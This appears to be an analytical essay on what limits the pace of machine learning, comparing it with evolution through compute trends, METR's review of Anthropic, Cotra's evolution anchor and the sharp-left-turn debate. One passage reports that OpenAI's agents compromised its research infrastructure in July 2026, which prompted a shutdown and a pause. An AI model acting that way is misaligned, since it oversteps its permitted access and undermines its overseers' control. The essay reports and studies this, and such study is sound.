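Neither trend can be derived from the rate of gradient steps. With the same chips and batch size, a model with a tenth as many parameters can take roughly ten times as many steps per second, but it will usually be less capable. Growth in two other quantities explains the trend better: the FLOP in a training run and the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it reaches the same capability with half the FLOP. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective computation, and Cunningham and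 colleagues use Epoch AI's data to relate it to the index:

points gained ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth factor of effective computation)

| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4 to 5 | 9 to 10.5 |
| Algorithms, low estimate | 3 | 7 |
| Algorithms, high estimate | 10 | 15 |

With the low estimate for algorithms, the total is 16 to 18 points a year, a little more than the index has gained. The high estimate gives about 25, which is far too many. The inputs are rough, partly because companies have disclosed little about their training computation since 2024.

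### Growth in training computation

By these figures, larger training runs account for more than half of the gain. If training runs stopped growing while algorithms still tripled in efficiency every year, the index would rise by about seven points a year, half its present rate.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The computation used in training runs has grown faster than that since 2010, partly because runs have become longer, but that will stop at the nine-month limit on worthwhile runs. A single run also cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely. Once run length and chip share stop increasing, training computation can grow only as fast as capacity, which would add about eight points a year instead of nine or more.

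Electric power, money and local opposition also limit capacity. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, fund most of AI companies' spending. That spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The supply of chips limits the pace of machine learning much as the food supply limited the size of primate brains, but investors can expand the supply of chips several-fold within a year.

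### Useful data

Pretraining uses text that people have already written, and the amount people write does not triple every year. Evolution has no close counterpart to this shortage. Each generation of beetles encounters real birds, which provides new evidence for selection as long as the beetles breed. A population can run short of useful variants, as Lenski's bacteria partly did, but its environment still tests each new generation.

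Researchers disagree about how much the shortage matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others, who found that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as having more data. If so, better algorithms can make up for scarce text. They also cite Beren Millidge's nearly opposite view that most so-called algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers can probably benefit from cleaning up pretraining text only once, but they can keep building practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may be able to help.

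Nobody outside the AI companies has good figures on what they spend on data. The most recent evidence comes from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic's internal records in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that data, algorithms or computation would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

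### Experiments at large scale

Better algorithms come mostly from experiments, and most experiments fail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. METR called the estimate very uncertain.

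Experiments also use most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation for the final training runs of its products.

Researchers could save computation by testing ideas on small models, but the results do not always carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that the efficiency of pretraining algorithms has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Some of the most valuable improvements must therefore look unimpressive in a small test. A developer might have enough computing power for 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of full size, but only a handful near full size.

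This is similar to the small supply of mutations in a small population, although researchers can drop hopeless ideas in advance.

### Slow feedback on long tasks

Slow feedback is the closest thing machine learning has to long generations. Some delays come from waiting for real-world results rather than from computation. Anthropic gives the example of a drug whose effects become clear only after decades of use.

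People cause other delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analyses how its researchers used coding agents over six months. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In such a session, even an infinitely fast agent would save only a fifth of the time. This waiting slows the company as a whole less, because one person can direct several agents at once and some can wait overnight with little harm.

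### Reliable evaluation

Developers need to know whether a change improved a model, but chance variation in test scores can hide small improvements. Suppose a new training method raises a model's true success rate from 50% to 51%. On a test with 200 questions, chance typically shifts each score by about 3.5 percentage points, much more than the one-point gain. The test would need about 20,000 questions for the gain to be twice the typical error in the difference between the two scores. Similarly, genetic drift can outweigh the effect of a small advantage in a small population.

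A test can also measure the wrong thing, a problem biological evolution does not have. Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, so no separate score is involved. A benchmark score is only a proxy for the ability a developer wants. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting this automation.

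Good tests also become obsolete quickly. Success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum within 15 months. Replacing such tests takes longer as models improve, because evaluators may have to pay someone to work for a month to measure how long people need for a month-long task.

### Decisions to delay or pause

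Developers can delay a model because it might be dangerous, whereas natural selection cannot hold back a useful mutation for that reason. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI then restricted work on its new Astra model further, on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computation for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved most of the chips to other work, and the computation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about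 2%. Restrictions on one model can thus greatly slow work on that model while hardly changing how much AI research a company does.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. How much deliberate restraint limits the pace of machine learning therefore depends on agreements that nobody has yet made, so past rates of progress are a poor guide to its effect.

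### How much AI speeds up AI research

Several of these limits come from a shortage of skilled people, and AI systems now do part of those people's work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

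The agents do best when somebody has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make that code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was.

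In another Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Human researchers have to run large experiments because they face the same difficulty.

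The evidence on AI models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and had a Claude model judge whether the human or an AI had proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time.

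This help makes the whole company faster, but by much less than employees' estimates suggest. In March 2026 the median respondent in a survey of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that research labour had sped up only about 1.55-fold. METR (2026) also doubted an earlier Anthropic survey, because its sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

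METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best independent evidence so far. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed none of the acceleration to faster growth in computation and about 80% to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. In September Anthropic had found no sustained twofold speed-up, and its technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

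The finding has serious weaknesses. The tests cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Epoch AI's index showed no comparable doubling across the industry up to September. Both results can be right, since one company can improve quickly by catching up with its competitors.

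In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the overall gain could be much smaller, because the work that AI doesn't speed up still takes as long as before. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would only double. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

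### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Better models would have to make research more productive, which would improve the algorithms, which would produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research effort gained per index point × 6.5 > 1

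The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. The estimate is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from the formula for index points. Each additional point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

A rough estimate of the actual figure comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. One point of progress then leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of 2 to 2.5 points. With Redwood Research's estimate of a 1.55-fold gain, the figure is less than 3% per point and the total is only about 1.2 points.

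So a loop of this strength amplifies the progress that comes from more chips and researchers, but progress cannot keep accelerating without them. This is compatible with METR's finding. While the supply of chips and researchers keeps growing, a loop that turns one point of progress into two would eventually double the pace.

The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current figure is probably higher and still rising. The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1, and each index point has to contribute more than 15%.

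A loop that passes the threshold could later fall below it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Some kinds of improvement also have little room to continue. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments and for the models they design. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability, C, depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, and training computation, T:

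C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25, and raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 25. Doubling T raises it to 100. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then make no further progress until somebody built more data centres. The real relationship is surely less strict, but algorithms have improved faster at large scale, which suggests that it has something like this form. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation, that developers may have concentrated on algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected computation to keep growing. If that growth stopped, human and AI researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on existing chips.

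## Evolution's total computation as a forecasting yardstick

The supply of chips determines how much computation developers can use for training, but a forecaster also needs to know how much would be enough for human-level AI. No theory gives that number, so some forecasters estimate it from evolution. Animals' nervous systems performed a vast but finite amount of computation while natural selection was producing the human brain. If engineers could run a search comparable to natural selection on computers, a similar amount of computation should be enough, even if they never learned how intelligence works. Forecasters call such an estimate an evolution anchor.

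Evolution's slowness does not matter here. A faster computer reaches the same total sooner, so only the total has to be right.

### Counting the operations

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. TAI stands for transformative AI, which here means roughly AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She multiplied three numbers:

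time × animals alive at once × operations per animal per second

Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably arose around the time animals separated from other complex life. Cotra puts this at 600 million years ago, which is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and rounds it to 10¹⁶.

For the number of animals she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today, and she takes 10²¹. The laboratory nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra assumes 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm, a little over one per synapse. The total is

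10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Worms are a reasonable basis for estimating the computation behind the origin of human intelligence. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each perform a total of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. Humans have also been numerous only very recently, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same throughout, so the average ancestor was much more like a worm than a person.

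Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar count from insects. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (about 100,000), and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time. An electrically realistic model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than the electrically realistic one.

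We can use those figures to see which of Cotra's inputs matters most. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons.

| Input | Cotra's value | How far off it could be | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ seconds | Two or three times too low | Up to 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Animals alive at once | 10²¹ | Ten times in either direction | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴² |
| Operations per animal per second | 10,000 | 30 times too low with the very simple neuron model, 36,000 times with the realistic one | 3 × 10⁴² to 4 × 10⁴⁵ |

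The result depends most on how closely a simulation has to copy a neuron, which nobody knows. The same uncertainty affects Shulman and Bostrom's calculation that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Their inputs give a low end of about 10³⁴, not 10³¹. Over a year, the corrected range adds up to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and Cotra's figure is slightly below it.

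### The anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast

Cotra used six biological comparisons, one of which was evolution. She gave each a probability of being the right guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Three assume a neural network on the scale of the human brain and differ in how much experience the network needs before it gets feedback on one attempt.

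| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-scale network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
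| More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

She combined these with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The forecast uses evolution's total computation mainly as an upper bound. Cotra thought it 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough to train transformative AI, and assumed that otherwise transformative AI would not arrive this century. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft using about 10²³ FLOP. By her count, animals together performed that much computation in under a second. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

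She expected engineers to need less computation than evolution did, but left her estimate centred on 10⁴¹. Her count leaves out some things that could raise it, such as the precursors of neurons or the chemistry of DNA in animals with hardly any neurons, and she treated these as roughly offsetting the reduction.

### Two arguments from evolution

Cotra's estimate is useful only if repeating evolution would work. Shulman and Bostrom examined this assumption in two arguments that earlier writers had tended to conflate.

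According to the argument from problem difficulty, producing human intelligence cannot be extremely hard, because a process without foresight did it, so human engineers will probably do it before long. This argument does not involve rerunning evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

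Shulman and Bostrom point out that a problem manageable for natural selection is easy for engineers only if people are good at finding new solutions, and evolution provides no evidence that they are. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the argument from evolution, because they would already expect engineers to succeed even on problems that evolution had failed to solve.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids this difficulty because engineers would run the search again on a computer, but doing so would require an enormous amount of computing power. In 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer performed about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and bring the fastest machine to 10³¹ FLOP per second, barely reaching the bottom of their published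 range. They concluded that a direct rerun was out of reach and that the argument depended on how much work engineers could skip.

### What engineers could leave out

A common objection to this yardstick is that evolution was not a search for intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, which have to keep changing because parasites do. Even where intelligence helped, a larger brain needs more energy and more years of growth, which could outweigh the benefit, especially in animals likely to die young.

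Shulman and Bostrom see these as reasons to expect engineers to do better. Engineers could reward only the abilities they want, with tests that gradually get harder. They could stop producing mutations that have always been lethal, and predict the effect of a mutation from similar ones. If a population got stuck on a mediocre design, they could adjust the search to escape it. They also have electricity, so they would not need to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, since their size depended on the food and space available.

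Her last point could greatly reduce the total. The 10²¹ worms represent a whole branch of the animal kingdom, and most were never part of a species ancestral to humans. If only members of the ancestral species counted, and there were 10¹² of them on average, the total would fall to 10³² FLOP. The other animals mattered as predators, prey and competitors, but an engineer might be able to replace them with something that takes less computation.

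Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. No company today could afford 10³⁶ FLOP, while a single modern AI chip could perform 10¹⁶ in under a minute. The objection is right that 10⁴¹ is a poor estimate of what engineers would need, but the savings are too uncertain to correct it into a usable one.

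### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Both arguments also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the existence of humans may not support this assumption. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is called an observation selection effect.

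If Earth was very lucky, the anchor is too low, because it includes the computation on only one successful planet, and a rerun of evolution would usually fail. If one planet in a million succeeds, engineers would have to simulate about a million planets, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

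Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely, and your room number brings the odds back to even.

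Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because it is equally certain either way. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence against it. This effect favors easier evolution only up to a point, because if intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took billions of years and that no aliens are in sight.

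This is a strong conclusion about biology to draw from almost no observations. Shulman and Bostrom note that self-indication also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of that to begin with. A forecaster who finds that unacceptable needs evidence of a kind the selection effect could not have produced.

### What octopuses and crows add

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, is evidence of this kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows make tools, although their lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, compare well with apes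 in several tests.

If human intelligence needed a lucky series of events to evolve, those events must have happened in the ancestry of any human observer. But human observers could exist even if octopuses and crows had never become clever, so these animals' abilities are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to memory and tool use without extraordinary luck.

Convergent evolution doesn't show how hard it was to evolve anything that all these animals inherited from their common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once and could have been very unlikely. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. Earth may also have been unusually suitable for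 the evolution of intelligence.

Convergent evolution also cannot show how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's. A crow's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human reasoning, just as a chess program cannot be extended to other tasks. The absence of other lineages at the human level is only weak evidence that this last step is hard, because humans already occupy the niche that a second such species would need and may prevent one from evolving.

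### How many lucky steps there could have been

The timing of evolution provides some evidence about these gaps. Suppose that intelligence required n steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all n happen in time, the chance that they are complete by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. The share of successful planets where intelligence arises as early as it did here is then

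(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

| Number of improbable steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |

Humans would have arrived surprisingly early if there had been 20 improbable steps, and almost impossibly early if there had been hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck cannot have sped up the whole course of brain evolution, since that would have taken a great many such steps.

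The timing cannot show how improbable each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. In the attempts that succeed, a lock that would normally take ten hours and one that would take a million years both open in a fraction of an hour. The timing is therefore as consistent with a single step that had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ as with a much easier one.

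The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Nothing obvious connects the time intelligence usually takes to evolve with the lifetime of a star. It would be a coincidence if the two were similar, so the usual time is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared long ago. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

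Under self-sampling, the evidence makes extreme luck after the first nervous systems less likely, but barely changes the probability of extreme luck before them. Uncertainty about those earlier stages matters less for AI, because engineers already have artificial neurons, though crude ones, and do not have to evolve cells. But it weakens the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to repeat what happened on Earth.

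### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's count also covers only what happens inside nervous systems. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the soil, weather, food and enemies that real animals already had around them.

If engineers used as much computation to simulate the environment as to simulate the brains, the total would only double. The environment would then get 10²⁵ operations per second for Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, or about 2 × 10¹² for each 10-metre by 10-metre square. An older games console can do about that much. This would be enough to simulate moving bodies and a reasonably detailed landscape, but not the chemistry that a worm smells and tastes.

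The same budget allows only 10,000 operations per second for each worm. If every worm needed 10¹¹ operations per second to simulate its surroundings, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computation. Shulman and Bostrom also consider letting robots evolve in the real world, but large robots moving at ordinary speed could take millions of years to repeat the important stages of evolution.

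They doubt that such realism is necessary. An artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning could well produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature. Some environments that take very little computation to run, such as the simulated Go board on which AlphaGo Zero trained, have already worked for narrower purposes.

This is a good answer for an engineer looking for a practical method, but it weakens the evolution anchor as an upper bound. The bound was persuasive because the process it described had already worked once. Nobody has shown that the same amount of evolution in a simple artificial world would produce general intelligence.

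### The dispute over upper bounds

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky (2021) rejected all forecasting of AI from biological quantities. His essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Computers reached it, but human-level AI did not follow.

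According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec could graph only the first. Since better knowledge reduces the computation required, a biological total applies to at most one method, and developers will probably use another. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky calls rerunning evolution "an insanely costly hypothetical approach" that appeals to people because it requires no idea of how to design a mind.

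Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, replied that this misreads the purpose of the estimates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he treats them as soft upper bounds, because by the time developers can afford an expensive method that works, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one. Discovering a better method would bring the date forward, which is compatible with an upper bound.

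Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. He objected that a method sets a bound only if it would work, and he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to a scaled-up GPT-3 was a strong contender for transformative AI.

Developments since then have supported Karnofsky's view on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that most of the improvement since 2020 has come from more computation, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But the forecast was wrong in the way Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, and she adjusted its rate downwards. When a later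 analyst updated the figures in a successor to her model, the expected date moved to 2030.

The evolution anchor had little to do with this error. Alexander found that keeping only the estimate for a brain-scale system that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the model's results, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. He also reports that Cotra had moved her median date to 2040 by 2022. She may not have changed the weight she gave evolution, since faster progress in algorithms would also bring the date forward.

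One advantage of evolution over the other anchors in this dispute is that it is known to have produced people, whereas it is a guess that a brain-scale network can learn everything a person can. But an upper bound as high as 10⁴¹ FLOP helps forecast only very distant dates. It is some reason to think that human-level AI is possible eventually, but hardly any reason to expect it in 2030 rather than 2060.

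### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 corresponds to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published figures for a training run. Evolution's total is about 200 trillion times larger. A run of that size on Grok 4's hardware would use about 6 × 10²² kWh, roughly the electricity the world would generate in two billion years at the present rate.

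The gap is somewhat smaller if we allow for better algorithms, since Cotra's figure assumes those of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year until 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. The 10²⁹ FLOP is about a hundredth of the median for a brain-scale network with quick feedback.

By Cotra's count, animals performed as much computation in about 50 seconds as Grok 4's training used. Yet language models can write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems, which no animal except humans can do. Developers have not published the training computation of most newer models, but even a run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would be 11 orders of magnitude short of evolution's total. Training a system to do these things clearly takes less computation than evolution used.

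Gradients explain part of the 200-trillion-fold difference because they greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The difference also arises because evolution was mostly doing other things, and its size depends on which animals are counted. Nobody can say how much each factor contributes, so the figure does not show that gradient descent is 200 trillion times as efficient as natural selection.

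The gap also does not measure how far AI is from human level. A developer could reach human-level AI without closing much of the gap if 10⁴¹ FLOP is far more than necessary. Even closing the whole gap might not be enough if today's methods cannot produce some essential ability.

The comparison is even harder because language models train on text written by people, whose brains evolved. Strict accounting would add evolution's computation to the model's. Grok 4 would then have taken slightly more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the gap between its total and evolution's would disappear. A fairer test would be a system that became generally intelligent without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well.

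## What the rapid rise of humans implies about AI

The evolution anchor adds up everything evolution did but ignores when the results appeared. Other forecasters start from the timing. The human and chimpanzee lineages split some six or seven million years ago, so the whole difference between the two species arose in less than 0.2% of the history of life. Yet only humans build aircraft and spacecraft and edit genes. If capability jumped so late and so fast in evolution, it may also jump in a short stretch of AI training after a long period of modest progress.

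### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave this inference its best-known name, the "sharp left turn". The term refers to the moment when, he predicts, some AI system will begin to work very well far outside the situations it was trained on. The system could then master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive skills. Soares cites humans as a precedent, since people reached the Moon without first being bred for generations as rocket engineers. He expects the system's alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intended) to fail at the same time.

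Soares argues that the same general lessons about how to think accurately can be learned from many different tasks, so a system with enough training will pick them up and can then apply them almost anywhere. He does not mean that the system would redesign itself. He points out that people outstrip other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds.

He cites airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity as evidence of a jump, because humans with machines far exceed every other animal in all three. But powered flight began in 1903, and the human brain came close to its present volume about 300,000 years ago. On these measures, the jump came in the last 0.04% of the time people have had such brains. A better brain may have been necessary for the jump, but something else must explain its timing.

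### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that humans rose abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's success depends on skills that only partly overlap with those needed for science or for building on other people's knowledge. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection had not favored those changes. Selection does not favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, although their group may gain a great deal.

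Christiano expected AI to develop more smoothly because developers want useful systems from the start. A quantity tends to rise steadily when everybody is working to improve it, but it can change suddenly when conditions change if nobody is optimising it.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) found this argument plausible but far from convincing. He split it into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He stressed that both figures were rough.

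His doubts about the first claim come partly from how culture accumulates. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. Culture could therefore suddenly become worthwhile for a species whose memory and social skills improve slowly, even if selection never changes direction. Similarly, an AI agent that gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.5% about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, so steady improvement in accuracy per step can look like rapid improvement when measured by task length.

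The second claim requires developers to notice what evolution missed. Ngo recalls that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions. He adds that developers do not design a network's abilities directly. They may train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced the ability to do science as a by-product. An overlooked idea could also have a larger effect if it is found later, when more computing power is available.

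So Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect steady progress on whatever developers measure and reward, and the steady rise in Epoch AI's index is consistent with this. It is a weaker reason to expect steady progress in abilities that developers do not measure.

### Pope's explanation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues in five steps that humans rose rapidly because they began passing on knowledge that would otherwise have been lost at death.

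1. Brains learn in far more steps than evolution takes. At a cautious two updates per second, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the species' genes once.
2. In other species, what an animal has learned disappears when it dies.
3. Human culture saved some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution proceeds.
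4. Human capability could therefore soar without any sudden improvement in the brain.
5. AI training already keeps what it learns, so developers have no comparable loss to eliminate.

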